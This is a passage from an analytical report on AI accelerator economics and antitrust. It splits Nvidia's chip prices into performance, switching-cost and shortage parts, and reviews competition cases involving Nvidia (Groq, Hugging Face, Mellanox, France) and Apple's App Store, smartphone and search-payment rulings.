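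With costs unchanged, a 40 percent price increase would raise Nvidia's margin from 75 to 82 percent. If it eliminated only the roughly 15 percent of demand that Nvidia expected to leave unmet, the elasticity of demand would be about 0.5, well below the 1.33 in the textbook rule. A monopolist facing such customers would keep raising its price, so Nvidia evidently isn't trying to earn as much as possible from each quarter's chips. However, the estimate depends on theoretical computing speed, which customers rarely achieve.

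Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, found that the H100 was so expensive when it replaced the A100 that buyers got little more performance per dollar. With Rubin, by contrast, the equipment costs only about 2 percent more per watt than GB300 while performance per watt has more than doubled, so buyers keep most of the improvement. Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia may be wary of competition authorities and of driving customers to other chips.

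Even with this restraint, Nvidia's own price may include a shortage premium. It could be lower than a desperate buyer would pay but well above what Nvidia could charge if AMD and Google had chips to spare.

### What the largest buyers pay

The theory of switching costs predicts that small buyers pay the largest premiums. Nvidia charges most customers similar prices for its GPUs, but Nishball and colleagues found that a smaller cloud company could pay twice as much as a hyperscaler for the same network switch. In one comparison, networking that was 94 percent more expensive raised the cost of a cluster by 10 percent. A difference of that size is plausible, since the premium in the earlier example was about 1 percent for the large buyer and 17 percent for the small one. But smaller clouds may pay more because they lack networking engineers, which has little to do with CUDA.

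Large customers also get more time to pay. Nvidia took an average of 60 days to collect payment in the quarter to July 2026, up from 45 according to Tunguz. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the extra 15 days are worth only 0.2 percent of the price. Nvidia attributes the increase to large orders from customers with strong credit, while Tunguz attributes it to buyers that need financing.

Nvidia's financing can act as a much bigger hidden discount, and the company expects the AI developers it finances to account for about a quarter of its business next year.

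AMD's real prices are even harder to observe because it has promised shares to OpenAI and Meta, which plan to buy its chips. Shan and colleagues calculate that those shares could be worth about 105 percent of what the two companies spend on the chips, if AMD's share price reaches $600 and both companies buy everything they planned. OpenAI's AMD shares alone would then be worth $96 billion. If AMD needs to offer so much, even large buyers must see a serious cost or risk in choosing its chips. Some of that risk comes from production problems with AMD's first 72-GPU rack, which are unrelated to CUDA.

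Switching away from Nvidia may be getting easier for the most capable developers. Anthropic plans to use 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, and its head of compute, Tom Brown, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's serving software running on them. Making software fast and reliable is much more work, but a few years ago just getting it to run would have taken a team of engineers.

So far, the largest buyers have turned to other chips as well but continue to buy Nvidia's. Amazon agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, despite having its own accelerator. Nvidia's sales to other data-centre customers have grown faster than its sales to hyperscalers, partly because hyperscalers rent some Nvidia chips from smaller clouds, and Nvidia counts those chips as sales to other customers.

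The prediction that large buyers will leave Nvidia first is hard to test during a shortage, because a company that can't get enough accelerators will use Nvidia's, AMD's and its own, even if switching would cost it little. It doesn't have to decide whose chips to stop buying until it has a surplus.

### A range for the split

The table uses the available evidence to give a rough range for how the price of a B200 would divide for a buyer of 500,000 chips, depending on how much faster Nvidia's chip is than a rival's. It assumes that the B200 sells for $35,000, the middle of Huang's range, and that both chips cost the same to produce. It also assumes that each supplier needs another $3,600 per chip to pay for development and a normal return, and that each chip has $20,000 of other costs over its life.

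| Part of the price | 10% faster | 40% faster | 70% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $6,400 | $6,400 | $6,400 |
| Development and normal return | $3,600 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Better performance | $3,000 | $12,000 | $21,000 |
| Switching cost | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Shortage and weak price competition | $21,600 | $12,600 | $3,600 |

Better performance accounts for between 9 and 60 percent of the price, and shortage together with weak price competition accounts for between 10 and 62 percent. Separating the two requires a more precise estimate of performance. For the small buyer in the earlier example, a switching cost of $5,000 would make up 14 percent of the price, and either the share in the last row would shrink by the same amount or the buyer would pay more.

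The benchmarks support the whole range. The B200 produced about 11 percent more tokens per hour than AMD's chip on GLM, while the more expensive GB300 produced 29 to 79 percent more. Customers who need very fast answers would see an even larger advantage. The left-hand column is probably more accurate for a large company that can tune its own software and use rival chips where they do best. In that case, most of Nvidia's profit on the sale depends on rivals being unable or unwilling to undercut it.

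The last row combines two causes that would disappear at different speeds. New factories would end the shortage, but AMD and Google might still prefer high prices to a price war. Separating the two causes would require knowing AMD's and Google's real costs and what they would charge if chips were plentiful. Nvidia would also have to disclose what individual customers pay and its gross margin on each data-centre product, and companies that have moved off Nvidia's chips would have to publish what it cost to port their software.

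The most useful evidence would come from a quarter in which Nvidia could fill every order, but it doesn't expect one before 2028. If it then kept its prices while rivals cut theirs, and large buyers stayed, most of its margin would have to come from performance and switching costs.

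## Whether the concentration harms competition

Competition authorities have to judge Nvidia's and Apple's conduct now, before Nvidia's supply catches up with demand, and a high margin isn't enough to decide whether either company has broken competition law. In the United States, even a monopolist may charge whatever its customers will pay, as long as it did not win or keep its position by excluding rivals. European law can also treat an unfairly high price as an abuse, though authorities rarely bring such cases.

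### Market power, exclusion and harm to buyers

A company has market power if it can keep its price well above the competitive level without losing too many customers. It may have gained that power by designing a better product, which is legal, or by making it harder for rivals to sell theirs. Conduct that excludes rivals does not always leave buyers worse off, because it may also have made a product cheaper or more reliable. To judge whether it harmed buyers, an authority has to compare today's prices and products with those buyers would have had without the conduct, which nobody can observe.

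The evidence that Nvidia has market power is fairly strong. In December 2024 the European Commission reviewed its purchase of Run:ai, a company whose software divides GPUs among users, and concluded that Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs. The Commission still approved the deal without conditions, since customers had other software to choose from. Apple's market power depends on how one defines the market. iOS runs on about 28 percent of the world's phones, but the US Justice Department alleges that Apple collects more than 65 percent of American smartphone revenue.

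Most accusations of exclusion against the two companies fall under four headings.

| Alleged conduct | How it could exclude rivals | The company's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tying | Buyers who need a GPU also have to take Nvidia's network equipment | One supplier tests the parts together and answers for faults |
| Favouring loyal buyers in a shortage | Buyers avoid rival chips for fear of a longer wait | Chips go first to buyers who can install them |
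| Buying a potential rival | The rival never grows large enough to force prices down | The technology reaches more customers sooner |
| Closing an interface | Other firms' products work worse than the owner's | Data is safer, and engineers can change the design faster |

Favouring loyal buyers is powerful in a shortage because it costs the supplier almost nothing. Suppose a cloud company believes that if it orders 10,000 AMD accelerators, Nvidia will sell it 20,000 fewer chips, each of which would have earned it $5,000. It would expect to lose $100 million, so AMD would have to cut its price by an extra $10,000 per chip to win the order. Nvidia would lose nothing, because another customer would buy the 20,000 chips at the same price. The cloud company's fear of losing supply can be enough to deter it even if Nvidia never makes a threat, which makes the conduct hard to prove.

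### The US investigation of Nvidia

The Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since Joe Biden's presidency. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes an inquiry into Nvidia's acquisitions, stakes in other companies and sales methods, including whether it pressured buyers. According to *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍), a Chinese account of the same Reuters story, officials are asking whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers who also bought its network equipment and Groq processors.

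If that happened, Nvidia combined tying with favouritism. A customer that refused would have paid the same price but waited longer, so the practice would not show up in price lists or Nvidia's accounts. The theory of tying also predicts the most danger in network equipment, although Nvidia sells boards that work with other firms' networks.

The department has not accused Nvidia of anything in court, and the public has learned of its questions through unnamed sources. An investigation can last years and end without a case.

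LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia could face an antitrust lawsuit over the financing it arranges to help neoclouds (smaller cloud companies) buy its chips. A prosecutor's strongest example might be the Ohio campus reserved for Nvidia's equipment, though Nvidia could answer that the campus might not exist without its guarantee.

Politics makes the outcome of the antitrust investigation harder to predict. Nvidia's board brought Jensen Huang back as chief executive on 23 November, a day after President Trump publicly called for his return, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). In late October, before Trump intervened on Huang's behalf, 鲍 saw no sign that Trump was directly involved in the investigation and noted that such inquiries often continue from one administration to the next.

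### France, China and the abandoned Arm purchase

French officials raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023. In a 2024 opinion on generative AI, the French competition authority expressed concern about developers' dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. In July 2026 the authority said its investigation of Nvidia was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). French law caps fines at 10 percent of worldwide revenue, or about $22 billion based on Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue. Authorities usually impose much less, and an order to change how Nvidia licenses CUDA could matter more to its rivals than any fine.

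China's case concerns Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which the country's market regulator approved in 2020 on seven conditions. The five public conditions cover bundling, supply, interoperability, open-source software and the protection of information (EconoTimes, *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal*, 2026). For example, Nvidia had to keep selling GPUs and network equipment separately and keep them compatible with other firms' products.

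The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 and announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the conditions and China's anti-monopoly law. It gave no details or evidence, and the announcement came during trade talks between China and the United States. US export controls on Nvidia's best chips may have made it hard for the company to meet the supply condition, even if it intended to comply.

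One of the undisclosed conditions may have had little to do with competition. In December 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on China, said Nvidia's top lawyer had revealed that the company secretly promised not to move critical technology to the United States so that China would approve the Mellanox deal (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026)). Moolenaar did not name the technology. Reuters could not establish whether the promise was one of the two confidential conditions, and Nvidia declined to comment (*Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026)). If Moolenaar is right, China used the merger review partly as industrial policy.

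In 2020, Nvidia agreed to buy Arm for $40 billion. Arm is a British company that licenses processor designs to Apple, Amazon, Qualcomm and many others. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could limit rivals' access to Arm's designs and would learn their confidential plans. British and European authorities were also investigating. The companies abandoned the deal in February 2022, so no court ruled on the FTC's argument.

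Arm went public in 2023 at a valuation of about $54 billion. Nvidia licenses Arm technology for its own server processors, so it got much of the technical benefit it had wanted without owning the company. That is a reason to ask whether a licence or contract would have achieved the same thing as any later purchase.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish, find and download AI models and data. It also maintains Transformers, a popular library that lets developers load a model with a few lines of code, and tools that adapt models to chips from AMD, Google, Amazon and others. Developers who don't want to run a model themselves can have the site send their requests to one of several outside companies that run it for them. When Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, Huang said the site had 18 million developers and 3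 million models (CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026)).

TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) puts Hugging Face's sales at about $150 million a year. The price is roughly 86 times that, so Nvidia is not buying the company for its current sales. But Nvidia earned that much operating income in about 15 days of the October quarter, and a very small increase in chip sales would repay it.

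Huang told CNBC that large cloud providers make up only half of Nvidia's business and that open models largely drive the other half. Asked whether he had paid to keep Hugging Face out of other hands, he said no. He said there had been other bidders and that his first reaction was to wish the company would stay independent. Less than a year earlier, Hugging Face had reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia.

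Justice Department officials want to know whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, as Stan reports. Nvidia would not have to ban anyone. It could favour itself in at least four quieter ways:

- The site could rank Nvidia's own models, or models tuned for its chips, higher in search results.
- The page for a model could offer a host that uses Nvidia's chips as the default.
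- Engineers could add support for a new AMD or Google chip months after they support Nvidia's.
- Nvidia's sales staff could learn which companies are testing rival hardware, and with what results.

Defaults can have a large effect. Suppose half of the people who deploy a model from the site accept the first host it offers, and that host uses Nvidia's chips 60 percent of the time. If the first host always used Nvidia's chips, hosts using those chips would gain another 20 percent of all deployments, even if the site still listed every rival.

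Nvidia has promised that nobody will need its computing to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said it would remain a neutral platform within Nvidia. Nvidia also says the platform will work with other cloud and chip providers, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). These promises rule out a ban on rival chips. Neither executive explained in the interview how the site would rank models or choose defaults, how many engineers would work on rivals' chips, who at Nvidia could see customers' data, how long the promise would last, or who could enforce it.

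Nvidia has a commercial reason to behave well. It sells more accelerators when models are cheap and plentiful, and developers who stopped trusting a site could leave it, since their models are files that another site could host. In 2018 Microsoft bought GitHub, where programmers share code, and programmers who use rival clouds still rely on it.

The contrary worry is that Hugging Face's tools make Nvidia's chips easier to replace. Some of Nvidia's other purchases do too. SchedMD, which it bought in 2025, maintains software that decides which machines in a supercomputer run each job, and Run:ai does similar work for AI clusters. The Justice Department has looked at both deals, according to 鲍. Each purchase might be harmless alone, but together they would give Nvidia control of several tools that customers could otherwise use to send work to other companies' chips.

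Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027, so authorities still have time to stop it or attach conditions.

### Groq, and whether a licence can be a merger

Groq designs chips for inference. It was founded by Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first TPU. Its chips hold a model's parameters in very fast memory on the processor itself instead of in HBM. The first version had only 230 megabytes of this memory, so a 70-gigabyte model needs about 300 chips, but each user gets answers very quickly. Because the chips don't need HBM, which is scarce, Groq was one of the few rivals that could have expanded without competing with Nvidia for memory.

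On 24 December 2025 the companies announced that Nvidia would license Groq's technology and hire Ross, along with Groq's president and other key employees. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two Democratic senators, put the price at $20 billion in their letter to Huang. Groq still exists and may license the technology to others.

US law requires companies to report large acquisitions in advance and wait, normally for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. An exclusive patent licence counts as an acquisition of an asset, but a non-exclusive licence generally does not, and neither does hiring people. Nvidia could therefore license the designs non-exclusively and hire the designers without filing a report.

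The senators point to a regulation that requires officials to disregard any arrangement used to avoid the reporting duty and to look at the substance of the transaction. They argue that Nvidia in substance bought Groq. A second licence is worth much less to another company now that Nvidia employs the people who would improve the design. The senators also cite an earlier deal, from September 2025, in which Nvidia licensed technology from Enfabrica, a start-up whose equipment connects large numbers of AI chips.

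The Justice Department opened an inquiry soon after the Groq announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, cites the New York Times for this and explains that the case would be hard to win because merger law usually depends on who controls a company, and a non-exclusive licence transfers no control. An Nvidia spokesperson defended the deal as good for innovation and consumers, but this does not address why Nvidia chose this structure. The most useful evidence would be emails or board papers showing that Nvidia considered an ordinary purchase and rejected it because of merger review.

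Even a clear violation of the reporting rules would cost Nvidia at most about $53,000 a day, or roughly $19 million for a full year, which is 0.1 percent of the deal's price. The department could also challenge the deal under the general law against anticompetitive acquisitions, which applies whether or not a company had to report. But it is unlikely to force Nvidia to reverse the deal, and a court could hardly order engineers to return to their former employer.

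Even if Nvidia avoided a review, the deal did not necessarily harm buyers. According to the senators, OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips, those talks ended when the deal was announced, and OpenAI later agreed to use 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. In March 2026, less than three months after the deal, Nvidia announced an inference processor with Groq's technology. Its customers got a new product much faster than Nvidia could have designed one, and Nvidia can probably supply far more of them than Groq could have alone. OpenAI also signed a contract worth more than $10 billion in January 2026 with the chip maker Cerebras, another source of very fast inference.

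The price is consistent with either explanation. Nvidia paid about $13 billion more than the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued Groq three months earlier. It may have thought the technology was worth that much when combined with its own systems and sales force. It may also have wanted to remove a threat. Nvidia's operating income was then running at about $144 billion a year, so avoiding a 2 percent loss of that income for five years would have covered the difference.

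### Apple and the cost of leaving the iPhone

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Apple in March 2024 for monopolising smartphones. They allege that Apple makes it harder to leave the iPhone by withholding functions from outside products. Their main examples are messaging, smartwatches, digital wallets, cloud gaming and "super apps", which contain many smaller programs that could work on any phone. Apple replies that a government victory would turn the iPhone into a copy of its rivals and make it less safe. In June 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case, deciding only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

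None of the five examples is an AI assistant, though the argument about super apps would also apply to an assistant that worked equally well on Android. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI filed a related lawsuit accusing Apple and OpenAI of shutting out other chatbots by building ChatGPT into the iPhone. A judge later let that case go ahead too.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest technology platforms, requires Apple to give outside companies free and effective access to the same phone functions that its own products use. This duty does not depend on the outcome of a lawsuit. In March 2025 the European Commission specified how Apple must do this for nine functions, mostly for connected devices, such as showing notifications on another company's watch. Apple has challenged that decision in court. The Commission has not set equally specific requirements for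 Siri, but in January 2026 it began to define how Google must give rivals access to the Android functions that Gemini uses, and it could apply the same reasoning to Apple.

To handle the hotel request described at the beginning, a rival assistant would have to open when the owner holds the side button, search the index of messages and email, and act inside other apps. In Japan, where a similar law took effect in December 2025, iPhone owners can already assign the side button to another company's voice assistant. That helps only with the first step. An assistant that can't search the owner's email won't find the booking, however good its model is.

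Apple has a serious privacy argument against giving rival assistants the whole index. It can check the software on the servers that handle Siri AI requests, but it has no such control once an email reaches another company's data centre. As a compromise, the phone could search the index itself, show the owner the matching message and send only that message to the rival assistant. This would protect more data, but it would be slower, and a rival could fairly object if Siri AI did not have to ask permission in the same way.

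Both sides can cite Apple's plan to hold back Siri AI from European iPhones at launch. Apple can say the law causes the delay, because it will not release a feature until it can share it safely, while critics can say Apple is using the delay to turn voters against the law. Apple's explanation would be more convincing if it published what it had to change before launching in Europe.

### Rulings on the App Store

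Courts have gone further on the App Store than on access to the phone. In a case brought by the game company Epic, a California judge ruled in 2021 that Epic had not proved Apple was a monopolist, but that Apple broke state law by stopping developers from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay. Apple then allowed links to outside websites but charged developers 27 percent on purchases made there. A developer that also paid a card company 3 percent therefore paid 30 percent in total, the same as Apple's usual commission.

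In April 2025 the judge found that Apple had deliberately disobeyed her order, and she barred it from charging any commission on purchases made through links. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the finding but held that a complete ban went too far and that Apple might be allowed a reasonable fee. The size of that fee will affect how much Apple earns from chatbot subscriptions. On a $20 monthly subscription bought through a link, each 5 percentage points of commission would cost the developer $1 a month.

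The European Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for similar restrictions. In October 2025, a British tribunal held that Apple's commissions had been excessive. It put a fair rate for app sales at 17.5 percent, compared with the usual 30 percent, and estimated that developers passed half of the difference on to customers. On a £10 app, the overcharge was £1.25, of which customers paid about 63 pence. Apple said it would appeal.

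### Google's payments to Apple

Apple was not a defendant in the US search case against Google, but it stood to lose large payments from the company. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. The government then asked him to ban such payments and make Google sell Chrome. He refused both requests in September 2025, in part because losing the payments would hurt the companies that received them.

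Mehta barred exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, its browser and the Gemini app. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors and can sign default agreements for only a year at a time. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

Apple can therefore still collect its $20 billion or so, but has to negotiate the deal every year. A rival search engine can try to outbid Google each time, but if it earned half as much from each search, it would have to pay Apple 72 percent of that revenue to match Google's 36 percent. Google is likely to remain the default unless rivals can earn more from each search.

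The order probably doesn't affect the deal behind Siri AI, because it prevents Google from using its payments or its other products to make Apple promote the Gemini app exclusively, and Siri AI does not send anyone to that app. But if Google or Apple made a concession on the search payments in return for a better price for the Gemini technology, an authority that examined only those payments would miss it. The data Google has to share may help Apple more in the long run, because AI developers that qualify for it could become better alternatives to Google.

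### Which allegations have findings behind them

| Case | What an authority has decided |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales methods (US) | Nothing yet |
| Groq deal (US) | Nothing yet |
| Hugging Face purchase (US) | Nothing yet, and the deal has not closed |
| Nvidia's conduct (France) | No published decision, with the inquiry nearly complete in July 2026 |
| Mellanox conditions (China) | A preliminary finding against Nvidia, with no published evidence |
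| Smartphone monopoly (US) | A judge let the case against Apple proceed |
| App Store payment rules (California, EU) | Apple broke the law |
| App Store commissions (UK) | Apple charged too much |
| Google's search defaults (US) | Google kept a monopoly illegally |

The findings against Apple and Google are much firmer than anything against Nvidia, partly because their conduct was easier to document. Apple publishes its rules for developers, and the judge in the search case could read Google's contracts. Nvidia allocates its chips in private conversations with customers who will need more chips next year and have little wish to testify. The lack of findings against Nvidia is therefore only weak evidence that it has done nothing wrong.

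The rulings on Apple also have little bearing on AI so far. They concern payments in apps, most of which have nothing to do with chatbots, and no court has found that Apple disadvantaged a rival assistant. There is good evidence that Nvidia has market power, but the evidence that it excluded rivals comes mostly from anonymous sources, and nobody has yet shown that buyers would have had cheaper or better accelerators if Nvidia had behaved differently. As long as memory supply limits the number of accelerators, pushing one rival aside may not raise current prices, so any harm would come later.

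### What the remedies would fix, and what they could cost

| Remedy | Harm it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a merger | Loss of a possible rival, or of a neutral platform | Start-ups lose a buyer, and products may arrive later |
| A duty not to discriminate | Tying, favouritism and biased rankings | Inspections, and less freedom to negotiate |
| Open interfaces | Rivals' products that work worse than they could | Privacy risks and slower design changes |
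| Public or pooled compute | Small users who can't get or afford chips | Public money, much of which may go to Nvidia |

Blocking a merger works only before the people and technology have moved, so it could still work for Hugging Face but is probably too late for Groq. It can also reduce investment in future start-ups. If investors think a new chip company has a one-in-ten chance of selling itself to Nvidia for $20 billion, that chance is worth $2 billion to them. If Nvidia can't buy the company and the best other buyer would pay $7 billion, the same chance is worth $700 million, and investors will put less into the next start-up. But start-ups that plan from the beginning to sell themselves to Nvidia add less competition than start-ups that plan to compete with it.

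A duty not to discriminate would address the accusations about chip allocation. Nvidia could still supply customers with finished buildings first, which keeps chips out of warehouses, but it could not consider what else those customers bought. An auditor could compare wait times for similar customers who did and did not also order from AMD. The duty would require little change from Nvidia if its account of its policy is true. The equivalent for Hugging Face would be to publish its ranking rules and base its defaults on speed and price. Such duties would not make chips cheaper, because they would change who gets scarce accelerators without increasing the supply.

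Opening interfaces can mean several things for Nvidia, some much more harmful than others. Its CUDA licence restricts developers from translating the output of its tools to run on other companies' chips. Removing that restriction would not slow down any Nvidia chip. Requiring Nvidia to keep its low-level instructions stable would do much more harm, and might have blocked Blackwell's new matrix instructions and the speed they brought. For Apple, the main drawbacks are reduced privacy and delay, which increase with each function it opens. Letting owners reassign a button exposes almost no data, but opening the index of their messages exposes nearly everything.

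Publicly funded compute helps universities and small companies without changing Nvidia's conduct. The European Union, for example, has planned a €20 billion fund for several very large AI data centres. That is about a fifth of what Nvidia's data-centre business sold in one quarter. If the centres buy Nvidia's systems, they will add to the demand that keeps its prices high.

Pooling could do more by letting small buyers spread the cost of porting software over as many chips as a large buyer does. The buyer of 1,000 chips in the earlier example would pay a premium of up to $5,000 a chip to avoid a $5 million porting bill. If fifty such buyers ordered together and ported their shared software once, for $20 million, they would pay a premium of at most $400 a chip to avoid it. They would have to agree on the software, and research groups often want different things. A public pool could also reserve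 part of its orders for rival accelerators. This would give a new chip designer its first large customer, but researchers would have slower machines for a while if the chip performed poorly.
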